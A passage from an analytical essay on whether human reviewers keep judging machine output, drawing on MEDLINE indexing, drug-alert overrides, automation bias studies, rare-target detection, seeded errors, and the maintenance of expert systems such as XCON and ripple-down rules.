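The audits also came too late to influence the decision to withdraw human review. The library automated all indexing in April 2022, and the first two large audits appeared in January 2025, nine months after the library had replaced the software they examined. They could still warn searchers about records which that software had indexed.

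### Whether the speed was worth the errors

An article waiting for an indexer has no headings, so a search by headings misses it. In 2021, articles that people indexed without the software waited an average of 145 days. Software ends the wait but may permanently leave out the heading that a searcher needs.

Suppose that a human indexer always assigns that heading after 145 days, while software works immediately and assigns it with probability R, its recall. Over T days, the article is missing from the search for 145 days under human indexing and for an average of (1 − R)·T days under automation. The two are equal when

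T = 145/(1 − R).

That is about nine months at the old software's recall of 49%, and about 21 months at the library's estimate of 77% for MTIX. Automation is better for a doctor who wants this month's research and worse for someone gathering ten years of trials. The calculation favors human indexing because it ignores the headings that people miss. It also assumes that the wait would have stayed at 145 days, which is unlikely given the backlog. Both kinds of searcher can also search the words of titles and abstracts, but they will get more irrelevant results.

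The library had options between full review and none, and curators still look at about a third of records, or 300,000 to 430,000 a year at recent volumes. At $10 a record, having people index the rest from scratch would cost $6 million to $8.5 million a year. Having them check MTIX's drafts would presumably cost less. Whether either would be worth the money depends on how many important concepts MTIX misses.

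The timing fits the bottleneck forecast better than it fits an orderly handover to capable machines. In 2022, the software that took over still missed about half of the headings people would have assigned, and a much better version came two years later. The library had tested its software for years and announced each step, but it seems to have chosen the date because of the size of the backlog.

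## Whether reviewers keep judging when most proposals are right

Neither the surveys of MEDLINE's indexers nor Wikidata's counts of its volunteers' approvals measured what share of the software's wrong suggestions the reviewers caught. Better measurements come from hospitals, where software warns doctors and suggests diagnoses, and from laboratories where people search pictures for rare objects.

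People can stop judging by accepting whatever a machine proposes or by dismissing whatever it warns about. A reviewer who approves every proposal unread is correct 98% of the time if 98% of proposals are right, and a doctor who dismisses every warning unread is correct 90% of the time if 90% of warnings are needless. Both habits save time and rarely cause a mistake that anyone notices. The same person can also make both kinds of mistake. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

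Making software more accurate gives doctors more reason to read its warnings but gives reviewers less reason to read its proposals.

### Doctors and drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, a clash with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, 46% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and often recorded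 no reason.

An override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because doctors may be ignoring good alerts or correctly rejecting bad ones. Some studies therefore have pharmacists or physicians check patients' charts and decide whether each override was appropriate. Nanji and colleagues did this in two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed:

| Type of alert | Outpatients: overridden | Of those, appropriate | Teaching hospital: overridden | Of those, appropriate |
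|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 82% | 97% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 68% | 62% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 52% | 98% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | not given | not given |

The outpatient doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but their kidney overrides were wrong far more often. Of every 100 kidney alerts, they accepted 22 and wrongly overrode about 69. Even if all 22 acceptances were correct, they acted on only 24% of the kidney alerts that deserved it. The same calculation gives a maximum of 78% for allergy alerts. If the doctors had judged each alert carefully, they should have overridden far fewer of the kidney alerts.

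These figures depend on what the auditors considered appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years, 2009 to 2011, and reports that 68% of a sample of overrides were appropriate, against 12% in the table. Unimportant warnings had already been screened out, which should have made overrides harder to justify, so its auditors probably used a more lenient standard. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

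### Why people stop reading alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

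Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that clinicians did not accept them less often over time, as they would have if they had simply got used to them. Clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer alerts either. But clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

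A drop of 30% is large enough that an extra reminder can reduce the total number accepted. At three reminders per visit and 19% acceptance, a clinician accepts 0.58 reminders per visit. A fourth reminder would cut the acceptance rate to about 13.6% and the number accepted to 0.54. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have received less useful ones, so adding a reminder for the same clinician could have a smaller effect.

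Doctors keep responding to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, and the paper's counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. A patient's having already tolerated a drug is a sensible reason to override a warning about it, so the doctors seem to have been judging these alerts.

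### Following a wrong suggestion

A suggested diagnosis is more like a proposal for a knowledge base than an alert is, because it can shape the doctor's decision, whereas an alert interrupts a decision already made. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of 74 papers, reports that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Some experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to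 46%.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians' reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, where it would have averaged 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

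A reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), when the software's diagnosis was wrong, doctors reached the same diagnosis in 57% of cases if they could see it and 40% if they couldn't. Some cases mislead both people and software. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and without the comparison to doctors who couldn't see the diagnosis, the software would have seemed responsible for all 57%.

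Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of a machine's false readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes were indistinguishable from those of colleagues without the chatbot. This is evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot, but the comparison does not measure how many of its mistakes they caught.

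People also defer to software more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026). INTERNIST-1's contributors needed about two hours per finding, mostly to read the evidence, so reviewers of similar machine proposals would be strongly tempted to defer.

### Missing what is rare

In these experiments, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan. Most reviewers of a good machine's work would see far fewer errors. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity since at least 2005, when Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures often miss a target that seldom appears. In a typical experiment, a person views hundreds of displays of scattered letters or X-rayed bags and decides whether each contains the target. People often miss about 10% of targets when they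 appear in half of the displays and 30–40% when they are rare.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other objects, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for psychology. Their sensitivity did not change reliably.

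A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose every proposal gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, by s standard deviations, but there is overlap. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts both kinds equally, will catch this share of the wrong proposals:

d = Φ(s/2 − ln((1 − e)/e)/s).

Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With s = 2, the results are:

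| Wrong proposals | Detection rate | Correct proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. The detection rate falls because a slightly suspicious proposal is probably fine when nearly all proposals are fine. Telling this reviewer to try harder would not help, but changing how much each kind of mistake matters would. If a missed error is 49 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the reviewer should catch 84% of errors even when only 2% of proposals are wrong. In a million proposals, the reviewer would catch about 16,800 errors and reject about 155,000 correct proposals. A project could handle that many rejections if "reject" meant sending the proposal for a second look.

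Real people adjust less than the model predicts, because otherwise they would miss far more than 30–40% of rare targets. The true effect may also be smaller than the published one, because Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if their results were dramatic.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they were right. Reviewers of a knowledge base rarely find out, which complicates the comparison. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and put more borderline items into a category as it became rarer. Reviewing a written proposal may be closer to sorting than to searching a picture, so some reviewers might reject proposals they would once have approved as the machine improves. It would take an experiment with real proposals to find out which effect dominates.

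Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, a better machine can still leave fewer errors overall. Suppose people review a million proposals. If 2% are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they miss 8,000 errors. If the machine improves so that only 0.2% are wrong, and reviewers catch 40%, they miss 1,200. But they now catch one error per 1,250 proposals instead of one per 83. At 8 minutes per proposal, catching each error takes about 167 hours instead of 11. This gives managers a strong argument for ending full review, even if no reviewer has become careless.

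### Ontology definitions from 2023 models

Biologists have tested how well curators can spot flaws in machine-written ontology entries. Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2023) describe a system for writing such entries in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*. The system takes a new term, such as "hydroxyprolinuria", looks up similar terms in the ontology and asks a language model to complete the entry. The study used ten ontologies on subjects such as cells, genes, diseases, food and the environment.

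The researchers withheld the existing definitions of recently added terms, generally 50 per ontology, and had three models write new ones. Ontology editors and curators then rated the machine and human definitions without knowing which were which. At least two people rated each ontology's definitions, on scales from 1 to 5 on which 3 meant acceptable:

| Author of the definition | Biological accuracy | Consistency with the ontology | Overall |
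|---|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.57 |
| Nous Hermes 13B | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.39 |

All three models scored above acceptable on average but below the human curators. Raters could also state their confidence in each score, from 1 to 5. At the lowest confidence, they rated machine and human definitions about the same. The gap in favor of the human definitions grew with confidence, with a correlation of 0.97. Some raters said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them.

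For a project that relies on approval, this means a reviewer outside their specialty may pass a plausible but flawed definition. However, the correlation seems to compare averages at only five levels of confidence, so 0.97 sounds more precise than it is. Raters estimated their own confidence, and nobody tested their knowledge separately. The study had no list of known flaws, so it can show that confident raters were harsher on machine definitions, but not what share of the flaws they caught.

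The models date from June 2023 or earlier. Current ones are far more capable and would probably write better definitions. It is less clear whether their remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to see, because the obvious ones are likely to disappear first.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

If a reviewer catches 20 of 100 known mistakes planted in the queue, the detection rate is about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%, whatever the approval rate. With 400 planted mistakes and 80 caught, the interval narrows to 16–24%. A reviewer who catches none of 100 is almost certainly catching less than 4% of mistakes.

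The project also needs to know how often the reviewer rejects correct proposals. Someone who rejects every fifth proposal without reading it will reject about 20% of the seeded errors and about 20% of the correct proposals. A reviewer who is judging will reject a larger share of the errors than of the correct proposals. One who rejects 20% of the errors and 1% of the correct proposals is judging, although not very well.

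Natural errors are usually too rare to measure whether each reviewer is still judging the proposals. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, spread over all the pathologists in the trial. Those errors are enough for a rough estimate for the group but not for each pathologist.

Airport security has used seeded errors on a large scale. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener immediately if a threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training. The maintainers of a knowledge base could seed errors in a similar way, as long as they removed any missed errors before users saw them.

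Seeding can change the behavior it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that rarely appeared, and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%. The benefit seems to come from targets appearing more common. Seeding can therefore improve detection as well as measure it, but the measured rate may be higher than the rate without seeds.

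A project can reduce this problem by seeding errors rarely, but it will then wait longer for a result. At one seeded error per thousand proposals, placing 100 errors takes 100,000 reviews. At 8 minutes per review, that is more than six years of one person's work, so the project would have to combine many reviewers' results.

The seeds must also resemble the machine's real mistakes. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. If the seeds in a biology database were all wrong species names, reviewers might learn to check species names and still miss a wrong gene function. Real machine errors that somebody found later by other means would make better seeds than invented ones.

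### Time and agreement

Projects without seeded errors can look at how long reviewers spend on each proposal. An approval that comes faster than anyone could read the text is good evidence of rubber-stamping. Otherwise, review time is a poor measure of how well people check. In the experiment where detection rose from 68% to 76%, people spent about seven seconds on displays with no target both before and after the improvement. Eye tracking showed that they looked at no more objects than before, but looked first at those more likely to be the target.

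Agreement between reviewers is also weak evidence, since two people who approve everything agree perfectly, and people who share a standard will agree even if it is wrong. The raters in the DRAGON-AI study agreed fairly well overall, although the less confident ones could not tell human definitions from machine ones. Auditors of drug alerts usually agreed closely with colleagues in their own study, but different studies reached very different conclusions about the same type of alert.

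Agreement on particular errors is more useful. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same proposals. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 50, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and about 100 errors in total. This works only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other. If another 100 errors look plausible to both, neither will list them, and the first reviewer's true detection rate will be 30%.

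### Whether skill explains fast approval

An experienced reviewer may approve a proposal quickly because the answer is obvious to them. Some of MEDLINE's experienced indexers worked faster without the software's suggestions, and a specialist can recognize a correct definition at a glance. Requiring a minimum review time for each proposal would waste these people's time.

The evidence supports this up to a point. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a small simulation with 20 residents, found that more advanced training greatly reduced automation bias. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Caruso and colleagues found that professional radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion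 for rare targets about as much as novices did. In the earlier model, expertise increases s, which raises detection at any error rate, but an expert still catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

Planting known errors among the proposals can show whether an individual reviewer is still judging them. A reviewer who takes three seconds per proposal and catches 90 of 100 planted errors should be allowed to keep working at that speed.

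### What helps reviewers keep judging

Deciding before seeing the machine's proposal, as the librarians who audited MEDLINE did, doesn't fully protect reviewers from adopting its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

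When physicians thought that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. Physicians who were already persuaded may have been readier to see support in the sources, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a project that attaches references to its proposals shouldn't assume that the references make reviewers more critical.

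The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both uses improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Reviewers who decide first also do most of the work that the machine was supposed to save. For a knowledge base, it makes more sense for reviewers to decide first on a random sample of proposals than on every one.

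Breaks and rotation have some indirect support. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss the rare ones mainly because their attention drifts. Moving reviewers to another task might restore their attention. But if reviewers raise their criterion for flagging an error because errors are rare, they will raise it again as soon as they notice that nearly everything is right.

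Researchers have tried several ways to make people search more carefully, with little success. According to Becker and colleagues, people still missed targets more often when targets were rare, even if they had to wait before answering, a camera recorded them, or an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not looked at. Results for having two people search were mixed. The effect disappeared when people were told to pick the object that most resembled the target, even if they thought no target was there. It returned when a second step asked whether the object really was a target. A reviewer could similarly pick the most doubtful of 20 proposals for somebody else to investigate. It is unclear whether the effect would return when the investigator judged those proposals, though a larger share of them would be wrong.

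Sending people fewer items works only if the ones that need review still reach them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that proposed ways of cutting drug alerts have worked only in single-site studies. Software can also withhold AI suggestions when confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this also increased false negatives, cases in which people missed a real problem.

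Laboratory results give a rough idea of how good a filter has to be. Suppose reviewers catch 65% of errors when errors are rare and 90% when errors make up half of the queue. A filter that produces a queue in which half the proposals are errors then has to pass on at least 72% of all errors for reviewers to catch as many as they would by reading everything. If it passed on 89%, as Wikidata's vandalism classifier did, reviewers would catch 80% of all errors while reading far fewer proposals.

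## Whether one change can be judged by itself: XCON and ripple-down rules

Planted errors and good filters can keep reviewers attentive, but attention helps only if a reviewer can tell from the proposal whether it is safe to approve. When the rules in a knowledge base interact, an expert can approve a medically sound rule and still make the program's advice worse.

### How a good rule spoils an old answer

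*Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* (Wilkins and Ma, 1989) discusses a rule that concludes, with a certainty of 0.77, that a patient who has had surgery and has a Gram-negative infection is infected with the bacterium *Klebsiella*. The certainty comes from 104 past cases. The rule's conditions held for 10 of the 23 patients with *Klebsiella* and 8 of the 81 without it. Of the 18 patients who met the conditions, 56% had *Klebsiella*, compared with 22% of all patients. The rule is therefore informative, and an expert would have good reason to approve it.

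Suppose a program already has two rules that point to *E. coli*, another Gram-negative bacterium, with certainties of 0.5 and 0.4. (These rules and the patients are invented.) Patient A, who recently had abdominal surgery, fits both rules. MYCIN combined two positive certainties a and b as a + b(1 − a), so *E. coli* gets 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and ranks first, which is correct.

Later the program misses *Klebsiella* in patient B, and an expert adds the surgery rule. The program now gets B right, but A fits the new rule too, so *Klebsiella*, at 0.77, moves ahead of *E. coli* in A's case. Nobody changed the *E. coli* rules, and a reviewer could not have predicted this from the text of the new rule.

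The expert could narrow the rule from surgery to neurosurgery, which Wilkins and Ma also tried:

| Condition, with a Gram-negative infection | *Klebsiella* patients who fit (of 23) | Other patients who fit (of 81) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any surgery | 10 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Neurosurgery | 6 | 2 | 0.92 |

With the narrower rule, the program diagnoses patient A correctly, and the rule is wrong about two patients instead of eight. But those two are now harder to diagnose correctly, because other evidence has to outweigh 0.92, and the rule no longer helps with four of the *Klebsiella* patients. The expert could instead add a rule that counts against *Klebsiella* in patients like A, but that rule would also be wrong about some patients and might need a counter-rule.

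Wilkins and Ma call a knowledge base "sociopathic" if every rule in it is good by itself but the program would do better without some of them. They argue that almost all knowledge bases with probabilistic rules are like this. Finding the best set of rules to keep is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast for large cases. A knowledge base of 370 rules has more than 10¹¹¹ possible subsets.

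Wilkins and Ma tried an approximate method on about 370 rules and 112 solved cases from Stanford's hospital. Deleting 21 rules raised the number of correct diagnoses from 73 to 80. The program recognized ten brain tumors instead of three, but it recognized two fewer cases of bacterial meningitis, and the number of patients for whom it reached no diagnosis rose from 7 to 12. They used the same 112 cases to choose the deletions and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new patients could well be smaller. They wrote that one such experiment was not sufficient.

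### TEIRESIAS: starting from a failed case

TEIRESIAS, a tool Randall Davis built at Stanford in the 1970s, addressed part of this problem for MYCIN. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, a set of University of Calgary course notes, clinicians who thought MYCIN had made a mistake had difficulty tracing the rules responsible. TEIRESIAS could explain MYCIN's decisions and help the clinician amend the rules.

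The expert began with a case MYCIN had got wrong. TEIRESIAS showed which rules had produced the wrong conclusion, or why the rules for the right one had not applied, and the expert worked backward to a faulty or missing rule. If a new rule was needed, the expert typed it in English. TEIRESIAS compared it with a summary of the existing rules on the same subject. For example, most rules that used the site of an infection to identify an organism might also include a clause on how the organism had entered the body. If the new rule didn't, TEIRESIAS pointed this out and offered to add one. It then ran the failed case again.

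This gave the expert much more information than the rule's text alone. But the comparison could only show that a rule was unusual, and harmful rules can look ordinary. The surgery rule, for example, has the same form as many others. Rerunning the failed case would have confirmed that the program now got patient B right, without anyone checking patient A.

Wilkins and Ma give an example in which repairing one case at a time fails to fix every error. A program with six rules misdiagnoses two of ten cases. Starting with one of the two, a debugger finds two rules that contributed wrong evidence. Deleting the first would make the program misdiagnose another case, so the debugger deletes the second. After that, at least one error remains no matter which other rules it deletes. A method that considers all ten cases at once deletes a different pair of rules, including the one the debugger kept, and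 gets every case right.

When they automated this kind of repair on real rules, it seldom reached an acceptable set. But they did not let their program adjust the certainties, because these came from case statistics. They concede that the repairs might have worked if the program could adjust the certainties, as an expert using TEIRESIAS could.

### XCON: half the rules changed every year

XCON shows what maintenance was like in a much larger system. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from a wide range of computer parts, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that did not work together. XCON, originally named R1, corrected orders and drew diagrams of how to arrange the 90 or so components of a typical system. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, Digital's manufacturing staff had used it regularly since January 1980.

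XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote *R1 And Beyond* (1984). *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year.

Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. The knowledge base was growing by roughly 1,000 rules a year, so new rules can account for only about a third of the changes. A reviewer who compared each changed rule with every other rule would have had to consider 19 million pairs a year.

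Polit, who worked at Digital, does not say how many people maintained XCON. If we guess that each change took a day to write, check and test, 3,100 changes would occupy 12 people for a year. Polit describes how hard it was to find staff. The first maintenance group was mostly engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language XCON was written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Its members then had no time to maintain XSEL, a related program for sales staff, so Digital had to train other people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

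The rate at which XCON's rules changed does not measure how often they interfered with one another. Digital kept introducing new products, and XCON would have needed new rules for them even if no rule had ever affected another. QMR's medical findings were far more stable, changing by 1–3% a year.

Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, which suggests interference. Digital would not have learned of this difficulty from the quality of XCON's output, because the maintainers were making up for it with extra work.

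Digital responded by starting to rewrite XCON in RIME, a new language for writing rules. Its developers also worked out how to divide the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialize in part of a product line that no single person could master. If 6,200 rules were split evenly into 20 modules and each rule affected only others in its own module, the 19 million pairs would shrink to just under a million. But a computer's parts share cabinet space and power, so rules in different modules can still affect the same order. Soloway and colleagues assessed XCON-in-RIME while Digital was still writing it, so they could only forecast how maintenance would go.

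### GARVAN-ES1 and the trouble with experts' reasons

A knowledge base much smaller than XCON's can also be hard to change. GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and was about a tenth the size of XCON, but its developers found it difficult to maintain and could add only about two rules a day.

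Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that the difficulty came from how experts explain themselves. When asked how they reached a decision, experts instead justify it, and the justification depends on the situation. For example, a pathologist may cite one test result to explain why a patient does not have a normal thyroid, and a different one to explain why the same patient does not have some other thyroid disease. Each reason is accurate and sufficient in the context where the expert gives it. Problems arise when a knowledge engineer turns such a reason into a general rule, because the program then applies the rule to patients the expert wasn't thinking about.

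On this account, reviewing each rule more carefully would not have helped much, because the expert would approve the rule while thinking of the cases it was meant for. Compton and Jansen proposed storing the situation along with the reason, and ripple-down rules were one way to do this.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a laboratory's program has one rule: if TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. TSH is the hormone that makes the thyroid work harder. The program stores the case that led the pathologist to write the rule, that of a 61-year-old woman with high TSH who took no medication.

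A case then comes in for a 34-year-old man with high TSH who takes thyroid hormone tablets. The program reports an underactive thyroid, but the pathologist wants the report to say that the dose may be too low.

The program shows the man's case beside the woman's and lists how they differ: age, sex and tablets. The pathologist selects the tablets as the reason for the different answer. The program turns this into an exception and attaches it to the rule that gave the wrong answer. From then on, it considers the exception only for patients with high TSH. If they take tablets, the exception's conclusion replaces the original one.

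The woman's report stays the same because she takes no tablets. Reports for people who take tablets and have normal TSH also stay the same, because the program never reaches the exception. If the rule "if the patient takes thyroid tablets, the dose may be too low" had applied to every patient, it would have been wrong for all of those people, but the pathologist did not have to think of them when adding it as an exception.

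If the exception is later wrong for another patient, the pathologist adds an exception to the exception, again by comparing two cases. The number of other rules in the knowledge base doesn't affect this comparison, so corrections need not get slower as the system grows.

The original method could give only one conclusion per case. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (Kang, Compton and Preston, 1998) evaluated a version that could give several, which a patient with both thyroid and kidney problems would need. A new rule in this version can affect more of the stored cases, so the expert may have to pick more features until the rule no longer affects those cases. The expert can still add rules without a programmer, but someone with technical skills first has to decide how to represent the data.

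Compton's group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form with about 550 simpler rules. They added ten rules an hour, up from two a day, probably in part because they already knew what the finished system should output.

### A minute or two per rule

The longest records come from pathology laboratories. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, adds some detail about PEIRS, which interpreted test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist wrote its 2,000 or so rules, about 200 of them before it went into use. PEIRS wrote comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked every comment.

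PEIRS's comments were machine proposals, so its record is direct evidence about human review. PEIRS gained about 1,800 rules in four years, or one for every 55 to 80 comments, depending on whether the laboratory worked at weekends. If reading a comment took 30 seconds, which is a guess, the pathologist spent 50 minutes a day reading comments. Adding one or two rules a day, at two minutes each, took no more than four minutes.

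PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not connect to it. Members of the group behind it founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. The company's largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules, and pathologists take a median of a minute or two to add a rule. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That totals at most about 98 hours, or an average of just under two minutes per rule. This average is consistent with the median, though both come from the company's data.

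*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) analyzed the company's user logs and found that pathologists kept adding knowledge for years, very quickly, whatever the size or age of the knowledge base. This pattern would support the view that review scales when people arrange the work for it. Compton has a small shareholding in the company, and many of the figures in the appendix come from its website. The logs are more trustworthy than a user survey would be, because they record what people did, but no outside group seems to have checked them.

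The minute or two covers only the last part of the job, selecting a feature of the case on the screen. The appendix explains that by the time pathologists start to add a rule, they have already noticed the mistake and know which feature is the reason for it.

Reading the reports takes much longer. Ripple-down rules made corrections quick, but the laboratories reduced review mostly by letting the program issue reports that no one checked. The company's customers issue more than 28 million patient reports a year, over 80% without a person checking them. At 30 seconds each, reading all 28 million would take 117 people working full time, and reading a fifth would take 23. The appendix gives no error rate for the unread reports.

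### Two thousand stored cases

QMR's developers protected old answers in a different way. A statement in one of its disease profiles, such as how often patients with alcoholic hepatitis have jaundice, is true or false whatever the other profiles contain, so a reviewer could check it against the literature by itself. But its effect on a diagnosis depended on the rest of the knowledge base, because QMR scored diseases against one another.

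In INTERNIST-1, QMR's predecessor, for example, a disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that its profile explained and lost points for each one it did not. Suppose a physician adds a finding with medium importance and an evoking strength of 2 to a disease's profile. In every patient with that finding, the disease now gains 10 points for explaining it instead of losing 10 for failing to. That 20-point swing can put the disease ahead of the correct diagnosis in an old case, even though the new entry is true.

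Miller describes how the team looked for such effects. Myers tested each new profile on an artificial, "classic" case built from the findings that textbooks emphasize. Testing then moved to harder cases from published conferences and local practice. The team named and stored every case, and analyzed about 2,000 in the first two decades. Every two to three years, it reran all the classic cases to see whether changes to the knowledge base had made the results worse.

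Analyzing a case with INTERNIST-1 took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the patient's record into the program's terms. At that rate, 2,000 cases would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Nobody has to translate a stored case again, so rerunning it takes little human time even if machines propose far more changes. Programmers rely on automated tests for the same reason, including for code that AI writes.

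How much the tests catch depends on the cases. If a change spoils one case in a thousand, 2,000 randomly chosen cases have an 86% chance of including at least one such case. If it spoils one in ten thousand, the chance is 18%. The classic cases were not random, and they were probably poor at revealing interactions. In a classic case the right disease scores far above the others, so a swing of 20 points may make no difference. In a hard case, where several diseases have similar scores, the same swing could change the diagnosis. The reruns were also two or three years apart, so a bad change could stay in use for a long time.

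Good results on stored cases do not guarantee good results on new ones. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use after testing it on 19 published cases that it had not analyzed before. It did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases.

### What repetition and unseen cases cost

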